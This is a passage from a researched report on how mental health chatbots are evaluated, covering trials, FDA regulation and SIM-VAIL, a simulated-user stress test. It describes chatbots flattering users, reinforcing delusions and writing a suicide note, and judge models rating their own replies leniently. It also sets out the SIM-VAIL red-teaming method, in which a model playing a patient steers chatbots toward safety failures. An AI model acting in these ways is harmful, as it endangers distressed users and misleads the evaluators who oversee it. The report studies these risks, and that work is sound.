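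The remedy is to analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who dropped out. Researchers then have to reach the people who dropped out or make assumptions about how they fared. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's advisers that more people stay engaged in a trial when they have some contact with a human. That contact may itself help people, so both groups should get the same amount.

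Even an average that includes every participant can hide harm. If 90 people improve by 4 points and 10 get worse by 6, the average improvement is 3 points, the same as if all 100 had improved by 3. Researchers therefore need to report deterioration separately and compare it with deterioration in the comparison group, since some people would have got worse anyway.

Researchers also need to record adverse events, which are harmful events during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them. Serious ones include deaths and hospital admissions. In many trials, researchers have not monitored these events. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes a systematic review in which only two trials had explicitly monitored them, though more recent trials have begun to do so.

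A report of no serious adverse events is hard to interpret unless the search could have found them. In the same publication, Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot Health, states that more than 1.5 million people used the chatbot Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. The company had a safety committee with an outside physician, and it checked users' reports, follow-up surveys and transcripts flagged by its language detector, which is more than many developers do. But at a plausible general-population rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 150 of 1.5 million people would die by suicide each year, whatever app they used. Many people probably used Woebot only briefly, and nothing suggests that it caused any deaths. The company probably detected no serious events because developers rarely learn what happens to people who stop using their apps.

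### How rare a harm can a trial rule out?

A trial with no serious events may simply have been too small to produce one. If each user has a probability p of serious harm, the probability that n users all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, researchers rule out any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If none of 100 users has a serious event, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 users without an event. At that rate, a chatbot with a billion users would harm a million of them.

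Three assumptions make even these numbers optimistic.

- The trial detects every event. If it detects only half of them, a clean record among 100 users is compatible with a rate of nearly 6 per cent.
- The harm never happens without the chatbot. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people in the comparison group have a crisis during the trial, and the chatbot doubles that rate. Detecting the increase would take about 24,000 people in each group.
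- Later users resemble the participants. Trials often exclude people at high risk of suicide, so a clean record provides little reassurance about them. The FDA's advisers asked developers to exclude as few people as possible.

During the Therabot trial, staff read all messages in near real time and intervened when necessary, according to the FDA. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it means the trial tested the safety of the chatbot together with its human supervisors, who may not be present in later use.

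### What evidence should come before release?

Published research on AI for mental health rarely measures whether a system helped or harmed its users. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 papers from five years of leading computational linguistics publications. Half relied only on technical scores, such as how closely a program's output matched a reference text. More than half involved no human evaluation.

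One proposal is to judge every system on validity (whether it does what it is meant to do), reliability (whether it does so consistently across time and populations), implementation (whether it works in real use) and maintenance (whether it keeps working as users and circumstances change). For a chatbot meant to treat people, showing validity requires evidence about both its benefits and its unintended effects, ideally from randomised trials.

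A system needs more evaluation as it matures. An exploratory system needs technical tests and supports no clinical claims. At the validation stage, experts and users have to judge it. Before deployment, developers need evidence on long-term effects, fairness and safety. Arnaout and colleagues picked 60 papers at random from their collection and found that 68 per cent were exploratory, the rest were at the validation stage, and none had reached deployment.

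One case study from Arnaout and colleagues shows the value of continuing to measure. A tool that helps people reword negative thoughts worked less well for users aged 13 to 17, and simpler, more casual wording improved results for that group in a follow-up trial. The framework is conceptual, and they do not say how much benefit or how little harm would be enough. They also acknowledge that most of their case studies lacked an explicit evaluation of safety or fairness.

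Regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough. In November 2025, the FDA asked its advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a clinician prescribes to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy. The advisers supported trials with stronger comparators than a waiting list, and a stepwise approach that starts with clinicians overseeing the device. They were more worried about selling it without a prescription, particularly for moderate or severe depression. A version that works without clinicians might have to perform as well as one with human involvement in long trials run by independent investigators. For children and adolescents, the advisers wanted large trials run by specialists.

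The FDA has not since turned this advice into requirements. None of the 1,614 AI-enabled devices on its list in late September 2026 was a generative system for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on the website of the app Veisund. Moen also writes that the agency had taken no public step since the meeting, but on 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices.

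In that paper, the agency considers testing devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, explains that a device would first be benchmarked on its clinical knowledge, safety and communication, and then have its performance confirmed under realistic clinical conditions. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if devices are monitored more closely afterwards. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy.

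Accepting more uncertainty about rare harms is defensible because no affordable trial could rule them out in advance. It is harder to defend accepting more uncertainty about whether a chatbot helps at all, because developers can find that out before release by running a trial with a few hundred people. They can't find it out by testing what the chatbot knows.

### Updates and monitoring after release

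A trial tests one version of a chatbot, and developers can replace that version before the results are published. Within days, OpenAI's April 2025 update changed how GPT-4o responded to users. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control such changes.

The FDA's meeting produced no agreement on how to handle systems that change constantly. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought they were nearly impossible to evaluate. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the FDA to examine changes before approval. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the Therabot research, argued that developers should keep testing their own systems while the FDA audits how they do it. The FDA already lets manufacturers set out planned changes in advance, but that procedure suits predictable adjustments better than a new model with an unfamiliar personality.

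Developers could learn more by randomising who gets the update. If they gave the new version to 24,000 randomly chosen users and kept another 24,000 on the old one, they would have a good chance of detecting a harm that doubled from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. But the test is useful only if it measures the right outcome, as OpenAI's trial of its April update showed.

Monitoring of both original versions and updates has to relate the number of harmful events to the number of people at risk. Forty reports of hospital admissions would be alarming among 4,000 users but unremarkable among 4 million. A developer therefore needs to define in advance which events count, give patients and clinicians a way to report them, and follow up a sample of users, including those who have stopped using the system. The FDA's advisers also wanted developers to track overuse and falling performance. Two speakers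 at the meeting called for a national registry of outcomes, and researchers from MIT asked for an interface that would let outsiders test each new version.

The FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO, which collects evidence after systems are released. One participant, Limbic, announced that in August 2026 it would begin offering cognitive behavioural therapy to older Americans with depression or anxiety. An AI voice agent conducts the sessions by telephone, and licensed clinicians review them and receive safety alerts. Limbic will collect data on outcomes and safety for the FDA. These data could reveal an unexpected danger, but unless the pilot includes a comparison group, they would be weak evidence of benefit, since many patients improve anyway. A related government programme pays providers for better outcomes, which also gives them a reason to prefer patients who are likely to recover.

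Good monitoring is expensive. Darcy, whose company employed a safety committee, a head of device monitoring and a statistician, warns that excessive costs may encourage developers to act as if the rules did not apply to them. Many developers are not subject to the rules anyway. The FDA's meeting covered products intended to diagnose or treat mental health conditions and left out the general-purpose chatbots that most people in distress use.

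## What have studies of real users found?

Researchers have run randomised trials of both chatbots made for treatment and the general-purpose chatbots that most people in distress use. The treatment trials mostly measure symptoms. Studies of general-purpose chatbots have looked more at loneliness, dependence and what people do with advice, and their participants were usually not selected for being in distress.

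### The Therabot trial

In March 2025, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues published *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, the first trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Through a national advertising campaign on Meta's platforms, they recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned each participant to use the chatbot, Therabot, or join a waiting list. Users answered Therabot's prompts about how they were feeling and could also start conversations. The developers had trained it on material based on established psychotherapy methods, including cognitive behavioural therapy.

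Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that among Therabot's users, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent, anxiety symptoms by 31 per cent and concerns related to eating disorders by 19 per cent. These figures compare users with themselves at the start, so they include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. If depressive symptoms had fallen by 25 per cent among people on the waiting list (an invented number), Therabot would account for only about half of the 51 per cent. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot's users did improve more than people on the waiting list for all three kinds of symptoms.

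The trial was small for the number of conditions it covered. An even split of its 210 people across three conditions and two groups would put about 35 Therabot users in each condition. By the rule of thumb used earlier for sample sizes, groups of 35 can reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more (√(16 ÷ 35) ≈ 0.68). Small trials that find an effect also tend to overstate it, because a result is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated it.

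The eating disorder result concerns prevention more than treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that these participants were at high risk but did not have an established disorder. After eight weeks, their concerns about weight had fallen more than those of people on the waiting list, but it is too early to know whether fewer of them will become ill.

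Staff supervised Therabot's conversations during the trial, and the researchers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to users in a crisis if no clinician oversees it. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, said in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that nothing replaces in-person care, but that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone for every available provider. For many of those patients the alternative is no treatment, so a waiting list is a fairly realistic comparison. But a service that needs staff to read every message will not reach all of them.

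### Trials since Therabot

Later trials have begun to use stricter comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, recruited 185 English-speaking adults online and randomly assigned them to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, to ordinary ChatGPT, or to a group that only filled in the questionnaires. Unlike the Therabot trial's design, this one can separate the benefit of talking to any chatbot from the benefit of talking to one made for therapy.

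The researchers call the trial a pilot. With about 62 people per group, it could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is 2.5 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 5. If a therapy chatbot were 1 point better than ChatGPT, the trial would probably miss it. That advantage would hardly matter to one patient, but it could matter to a health service choosing a program for a hundred thousand people.

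In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested the more modest idea that generative AI can get people to engage more with an existing therapy. Some of the researchers work for Limbic, the company that offers therapy by telephone under the FDA's pilot. Engagement matters because a person who abandons the exercises after a week can hardly benefit from them, but it is only a step towards better health.

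*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a longitudinal randomised trial at several institutions, tested support offered before problems become severe. Prevention is harder to test than treatment because people who start with few symptoms have little room to improve, and most would have stayed well anyway. A trial therefore needs many participants or a long follow-up to find an effect.

A pilot study gave a chatbot called WellnessBot to 26 adults with eating disorders. Their symptoms improved over time, but the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot.

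*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* pooled trials and found that rule-based chatbots, which choose their replies from prepared scripts, have a modest effect on depression, most clearly when compared with no treatment. It concluded that robust evidence is still lacking for chatbots built on large language models because the trials were too small. This does not mean the newer chatbots work less well. They may well converse better than scripted chatbots, but they can also make new kinds of mistakes, so trials of the older programs are a poor guide to their benefits or risks.

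Even the modest benefits may not last. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 18 randomised trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. On the PHQ-9, the effect on depression would be about 1.3 points. This effect peaked at around eight weeks, and three months later the researchers found no substantial effect on either condition. The meta-analysis dates from 2024, before the Therabot trial, so it provides little evidence about generative therapy chatbots. It still shows why trials that find a benefit at eight weeks need a later follow-up.

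### Where the 16 per cent figure comes from

*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* also states that only 16 per cent of chatbot interventions based on large language models have undergone rigorous tests of clinical efficacy. It cites a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues, who measured something slightly different. They sorted 160 studies from 2020 to 2024 into three stages: technical tests, pilot studies of how people use a chatbot, and studies of whether it reduces symptoms. Among the studies of language-model chatbots, 16 per cent tested whether the chatbot reduced symptoms, and 77 per cent were still in early validation.

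The 16 per cent is therefore a share of studies, not of chatbots. If a chatbot had nine technical papers and one clinical study, only one of its ten studies would count as clinical, even though researchers had tested it on patients. The word "rigorous" is also an addition, since the last stage includes studies that measure symptoms badly or, like the WellnessBot pilot, without a control group.

The figure is also out of date, since the review ended before the Therabot trial came out. A newer percentage would not be a good measure of progress either. Language-model chatbots accounted for 45 per cent of new studies in 2024, and a rush of early technical work can lower the share of clinical studies even while their number grows. The review does support the conclusion that clinical testing lagged well behind development. Across all types of chatbot, including older scripted ones, 47 per cent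 of studies looked at clinical efficacy.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial of a general-purpose chatbot, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the final analysis covered 981 people. The nine groups each combined one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) with one kind of topic (the participant's own choice, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

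All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether using it made people more or less lonely. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial could test whether the type of chatbot or conversation made a difference. The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, from March 2025, reported that it did. For example, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, at least if they did not use the chatbot much. The revised version reports no significant effects of chatbot or conversation type. OpenAI's summary of the research gives the earlier finding that voice was associated with better well-being in brief use and worse outcomes in prolonged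 use, so readers can easily come across a result that the paper no longer supports.

One weakness of the first analysis was that it compared people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. People were randomly assigned to text or a voice, but the assignment affected how long they used the chatbot: an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for that long was average. If keen people tend to be lonelier, the voice would appear to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect. Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can thus undo the advantage of randomisation.

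In every group, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and this correlation is the finding that remained after the revision. In the first version, these heavier users were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. That adjustment does not remove every difference between people. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

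The randomised groups offer a rough check on whether use itself does harm. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot for about 40 per cent longer than those assigned text. If more time with the chatbot made people considerably lonelier, the voice group should have ended up lonelier than the text group, but the revised analysis found no significant difference. This weakens the case that the correlation shows harm, but only slightly, because the extra time was less than two minutes a day and the voice may have had effects of its own.

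The participants were also mostly not the people critics worry about. Their average age was 40, nearly half worked full time, and 71.5 per cent had never used a companion chatbot. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After a week of use, when the researchers first measured dependence, it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. OpenAI notes that emotional use is concentrated in a small group of users, so its effects may not show up in averages. This trial therefore can't rule out serious harm to a person who talks to a chatbot for four hours every night.

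The University of British Columbia experiment included a comparison group that did a minimal activity, and found that a friendly chatbot reduced loneliness no more than a journal did. Together, the two trials give no good evidence that a few weeks of light use relieves or causes loneliness.

### What people do with a chatbot's advice

A single piece of advice can affect a job or a marriage by the next day, whereas loneliness changes slowly. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had people talk to an AI for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships. Many participants later reported following its advice, according to *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study of personalised language models. The researchers also found that the advice did not improve participants' well-being (*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*).

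People can follow advice without being influenced by it. A man who was already planning to see his doctor, for example, may say he followed a chatbot's advice to do so. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) studied behaviour with real incentives and found that neither AI nor human advice changed it, although people preferred the AI's. Perhaps people overstate how much they follow advice, or perhaps they follow it in personal matters but not when their own rewards are at stake. Researchers should be careful about treating reports of following advice as a measure of a chatbot's influence.

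*Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026), who varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for its moral advice. Few people adopted the advice when the reasons were bad. This result is reassuring about obviously bad reasoning, but much less so about a well-written reply that takes one side in a quarrel.

Such replies are common. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared advice from several language models with advice from people online and found the models more sycophantic. Participants in their experiments on flattering chatbots, described earlier, preferred and trusted the flattering replies, as *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* recounts, even though these replies left them less willing to repair a conflict.

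The researchers controlled which replies people saw, so the replies caused these differences. However, the differences are in what people believed and intended, and someone who feels less inclined to apologise today may still apologise a few days later. The null result on incentivised behaviour is a reason to check whether people act on these intentions before assuming that everyone who loses the intention to apologise also loses the friendship. The effect still shouldn't be dismissed, because delaying an apology can also do damage.

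The average effect on well-being may be a poor measure for people in distress because it can hide harm to some of them. If users readily follow advice, the benefits of good advice could offset the harm from bad advice in the average. None of these experiments selected people in a crisis, when it is hardest to question an answer.

### Records of real conversations

Chat logs show how people use chatbots on their own, rather than as a trial prescribes. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), researchers asked people in the United States, Britain and Canada to donate their ChatGPT histories and fill in a depression questionnaire. They obtained 187,093 conversations from 766 people, an average of about 244 each.

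Only 6,639 of those conversations, or 3.5 per cent, concerned mental health, and another 8.9 per cent concerned health more generally. Most of what depressed people write to a chatbot may therefore be the same requests for recipes and emails that anyone else makes. A safety system that monitors only conversations about mental health would miss nearly all of these messages, although they may contain clues such as the time of night or a change in tone.

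The researchers compare people with more and fewer depressive symptoms, weighting each person equally so that a few heavy users do not dominate the results. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because some of the dozens of language features they test will differ by chance. But linking a questionnaire to past conversations cannot show whether the symptoms or the conversation patterns came first. If depressed people receive more agreeable replies, the replies may have made their depression worse, or depressed people may have asked for reassurance more often.

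The questionnaire, the PHQ-8, leaves out the PHQ-9's last question, about thoughts of death or self-harm. This omission is common in online research, where nobody can respond immediately to a worrying answer. But researchers therefore cannot use the scores to identify people with such thoughts, for whom a chatbot's replies matter most.

Donated histories may also leave out conversations that people are ashamed of. The logs that Mehta, Moore and colleagues studied came from people who had already experienced delusions, so researchers can use them to trace in detail how conversations go wrong, but not to estimate how often that happens. Researchers would need both kinds of data, preferably with repeated questionnaires, to find out which early signs distinguish conversations that end badly from the many that do not.

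### Case reports, deaths and lawsuits

PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes how Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched patients' electronic records for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use might have had harmful consequences. The most common possible harm was worsening delusions, in 11 patients.

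This does not mean that chatbots harmed 30 per cent of the patients who used them, because a doctor has more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that a patient asked one for a recipe. Østergaard believes there are many more cases than these, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. He may be right, but the records would also omit patients whom chatbots helped or did not affect.

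The researchers caution that they have not shown a direct causal link. When patients get worse after a chatbot agrees with them, that fits the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe, but a patient entering a psychotic episode may also start using a chatbot more because of the episode. Østergaard still thinks enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he wants clinicians to ask these patients about their chatbot use. That seems sensible even on weak evidence, because asking takes a minute and the answer may explain a sudden change in the patient.

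News reports are an even more selective source, because journalists choose dramatic cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* examined 71 articles, which described only 36 separate cases. Most of the information came from journalists' accounts rather than verified clinical data.

Deaths are the most serious of these cases and the easiest to misinterpret. At the general-population rate used earlier for Woebot, about 100,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some would have talked to it shortly before. A list of deaths would look much the same whether the chatbot raised the total or lowered it.

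A transcript can show what a person disclosed, what the chatbot replied and whether a safeguard failed, but not what the person would have done without the chatbot. We can still conclude that ChatGPT should not have written a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg, even without proof that the note changed the outcome.

Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced users' suicidal thoughts and that the users then died by suicide. One family is suing Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, after a teenager who had formed an emotional relationship with one of them reportedly died by suicide. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, describe these claims as allegations that no court has yet decided, and warn that they are neither representative nor proof of cause. OpenAI has responded to such concerns with safety changes,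 including an October 2025 update meant to keep harmful conversations from escalating, but Diel and colleagues report that early independent analyses found signs of risk in the updated version too.

Lawsuits can produce evidence that researchers cannot get. A court can order a company to hand over complete logs and internal safety tests, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. But a verdict concerns one person and one product, and a settlement may leave open whether the product caused the harm. Neither would show how many other users the product had harmed or helped.

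### The state of the research on harm

The review by Diel and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, has done the most to organize this evidence. It covers the 119 papers mentioned at the outset. The well-known list of 22 kinds of harm comes only from the 32 conceptual papers, which discuss what might go wrong and contain no new data. Data security is the harm mentioned most often (13 papers), followed by bias and false information (12 each). Some others, such as confusion caused by an oversupply of chatbots, appear in only one paper each. These counts give some indication of what writers are concerned about, but very little of how often the harms happen.

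The table shows how the rest of the research is distributed.

| Subject | Papers | Most common type | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Conceptual (all 32) | 0 |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Replies to written test cases (18) | 1 |
| Reliance on chatbots for thinking | 15 | Correlational (5) | 3 |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlational, at one point in time (19) | 1 |
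| "AI psychosis" | 7 | Conceptual (6) | 0 |

The evidence is strongest for harm to thinking. In experiments, people who had delegated a mental task to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. But most of these studies concern schoolwork and essays, and it is unclear whether someone who lets a chatbot handle every worry also loses practice at coping.

Studies of chatbots for mental health support mostly test the chatbot rather than study its users. These tests show that chatbots sometimes reply inappropriately to written cases, but a real user may ignore such a reply or never receive one. Diel and colleagues found only one survey of how often regular users come across harmful content, and it suggested that this is uncommon. They found no research on whether inappropriate replies worsen users' mental health.

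There is more research on dependence, but it is hard to interpret. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76 per cent showed light to moderate dependence. With a rate that high, the scale may be measuring ordinary regular use. Diel and colleagues note that researchers have not properly checked such scales against clinical assessments. Many use questions taken from scales for smartphone or internet addiction.

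Researchers also disagree about whether chatbot use causes distress or results from it. Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that troubled teenagers turn to chatbots as an escape. Dong and colleagues pooled 21 papers and found that loneliness was associated with more chatbot use, and chatbot use with more loneliness. Both findings could be right, since loneliness and depression are different outcomes, and two surveys would not detect a harm that takes longer to develop than the time between them.

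The review left out research on benefits, so it cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It included papers without peer review and did not grade the quality of individual studies. Its last search was in November 2025, so it is missing most of the 2026 research on delusions and long conversations. Diel and colleagues describe work on "AI psychosis" as almost entirely conceptual, which was a fair account of what they had found by then but is no longer quite true.

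### Populations, durations and outcomes without trials

The people most likely to be harmed are largely absent from these trials. None of the trials set out to study people with psychosis or bipolar disorder, people in a suicidal crisis, or children. Researchers have good ethical reasons to be cautious, but people in all of these groups already use chatbots without the supervision a trial would provide. People who do not write in English are also poorly covered, though one paper in the review warns that false information from chatbots may be especially harmful to them because the models have less training data in other languages.

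The trials of Therabot, ChatGPT and the friendly student chatbot lasted between two and eight weeks. They were too short to show whether a person who talks to a chatbot every night for a year becomes better at managing distress or less able to manage without the chatbot. Even a year-long trial would test a changing mix of products, because the person would talk to several different models in that time.

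Researchers most often measure symptoms and loneliness. They know much less about whether users later see a therapist, keep their friends and jobs, or get worse, and little about what happens when support stops. After the companion chatbot Soulmate shut down, Banks and colleagues interviewed 58 of its users. Some compared the loss to the death of a loved one, and some tried to recreate their companion with another chatbot. The Therabot trial could have detected such a reaction only if it had taken the chatbot away and kept asking people how they were.

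## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

The people trials leave out, such as those with psychosis or in a suicidal crisis, are also the people a bad reply could hurt most. It would be unethical to test a chatbot on them if it might make them worse, so researchers often use simulated users instead, which are language models instructed or trained to play a person. ARIA calls such simulators "Crash Test Dummies".

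Simulation also makes rare failures easier to find. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 1 of every 500 conversations with people at risk. By the formula used earlier for trials without serious events, a tester needs about 1,500 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such reply. A language model can simulate the user in that many conversations overnight, while a clinician playing the user in 15-minute conversations would need 375 hours and would have to repeat the work after the next update.

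### How SIM-VAIL works

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, a four-step test for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops". In these loops, replies that seem supportive strengthen whatever keeps the user unwell.

1. Three psychiatrists wrote 30 user profiles. Each combines one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims. The user may want the chatbot to confirm a belief, approve a risky action, give reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms or glorify an extreme state of mind.
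2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user. Its instructions tell it to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure. It must not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime.
3. The conversation runs for up to ten exchanges, or until the model playing the user decides that the chatbot has failed. The researchers ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations.
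4. Claude Opus 4.5 scores each conversation as a whole, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each exchange separately. They give scores from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, of which 13 concern mental health, such as reinforcing false beliefs or inviting dependence. The main measure is an overall score for concerning behaviour.

To check these scores, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 exchanges without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. Their ratings correlated with the judging model's at 0.49, while two doctors' ratings of the same exchange correlated at 0.41. The judging model therefore agreed with a doctor at least as well as another doctor did, but the agreement was modest in both cases. Part of the disagreement is noise in the doctors' own ratings. If their errors are independent, the judging model would have a fairly strong correlation of about 0.77 (0.49 ÷ √0.41) with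 the average of many doctors' ratings.

The doctors were not necessarily experts in mental health. Ten named a specialty or role, and none of those was a psychiatrist. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, also scored a third of the conversations and agreed with the judging model more closely than the doctors did (0.73), but he had helped design the test.

The doctors rated the simulated users' realism 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1 per cent of the exchanges clearly artificial. But they saw one message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge whether a user's behaviour over ten exchanges was realistic.

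### What 810 conversations showed

At least 518 of the conversations, or 64 per cent, contained a reply that scored 7 or more for concerning behaviour. Scores were highest for users with psychosis or mania, intermediate for depression and insecure attachment, and lowest for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Chatbots did worst when users glorified an extreme state, sought closeness or asked for support with a risky action, and best when users wanted reassurance.

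Predicting the risk required knowing both the user's vulnerability and their aim. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder usually received fairly safe replies, but not when they sought dependence or help with a risky plan. Simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received less concerning replies. This supports the case for a user model, because the same kind of request called for more care with some users than with others.

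The low score for reassurance does not show that reassurance is harmless, because the worry could return the next day, after the conversation has ended.

Newer chatbots generally scored better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average score, 1.02 (lower is better), but it also played the user and judged the individual exchanges. With GPT-5 in both of those roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9. That was still better than the next-best chatbot's 3.02, though the researchers did not retest that chatbot with GPT-5. Four models tested as judges rated their own replies more leniently than other judges did, so it would be better to use a judge that is not one of the chatbots being tested.

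Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply in those involving mania or psychosis. The conversations followed four patterns: low risk throughout, a gradual rise, an early rise that persisted, and a rise followed by recovery. This fits the argument for testing whole conversations, but the simulated users were instructed to seek a failure, so some of the increase may reflect growing pressure that many real users would not apply.

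In conversations where a reply had scored at least 7, the researchers also replaced the first such reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was safer too, and scores over five further exchanges were about 0.4 points lower than without the replacement, a small difference on a ten-point scale. The result fits Mehta and colleagues' finding that chatbots tend to stay consistent with their own earlier messages.

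A single safety score would miss some differences between users. For users with mania or psychosis, the replies tended towards stigma and harm to other people, while for those with other vulnerabilities they tended towards dependence, avoidance and reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that making a chatbot more empathetic to reduce one kind of harm could increase another, such as dependence.

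The University of Oxford warns that the findings are not an estimate of how often concerning interactions happen in ordinary use, because the test deliberately puts chatbots under pressure. The data also cannot establish a minimum rate of harm, although the researchers' term "risk floor" could suggest one, since ordinary users are not trying to make a chatbot fail. The researchers also tested the underlying models without the safeguards, instructions and memory that companies add to their products, and those additions could make the replies safer or riskier.

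Matthew Nour, the senior researcher, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock. Weilnhammer is a paid consultant for Microsoft AI and founded the company pixelblot.ai. Microsoft AI paid for the doctors' ratings, and a grant from the UK AI Security Institute paid for the simulations. The nine chatbots they tested did not include Microsoft's own, Copilot.

### SimAI and the reward for a recoverable graph

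The simulated users in SIM-VAIL follow a written profile, but nothing specifies how one symptom leads to another. SimAI, which Li and colleagues published in November 2026, tries to specify these links by giving each simulated patient one of the graphs described earlier, in which symptoms cause one another.

The researchers started from 516 published psychotherapy cases and had GPT-5 turn each into six patient profiles. They then trained two small language models, the Observer and the Actor. The Observer produces the patient's graph from a profile or a conversation. The Actor uses the graph to play the patient, with 1 to 16 per cent of the links hidden at first. A hidden link can come up when the conversation touches on it, much as a patient may notice only in therapy that missing work makes their worry worse.

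There is no single correct way for a patient to talk, so the researchers could not train the Actor to match a model answer. They had it hold several conversations from the same graph, and the Observer then drew a graph from each conversation without further training. The score of a conversation is:

score = similarity (graph drawn from the conversation, original graph)

Suppose the original graph has four links. In one conversation the patient mentions lying awake over missed shifts and then oversleeping, and the Observer recovers three of the links. In another the patient only repeats that everything is awful, and the Observer recovers one. Training makes the Actor more likely to talk as it did in the first conversation.

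This is a clever way to reward consistency, but it favours patients who reveal how their problems fit together, whereas many people in distress hide this or do not know it themselves. The hidden links only partly solve this problem. A patient who conceals suicidal thoughts for an entire conversation would give the Observer very little to infer them from, so the training could discourage the behaviour that is hardest for a chatbot to handle.

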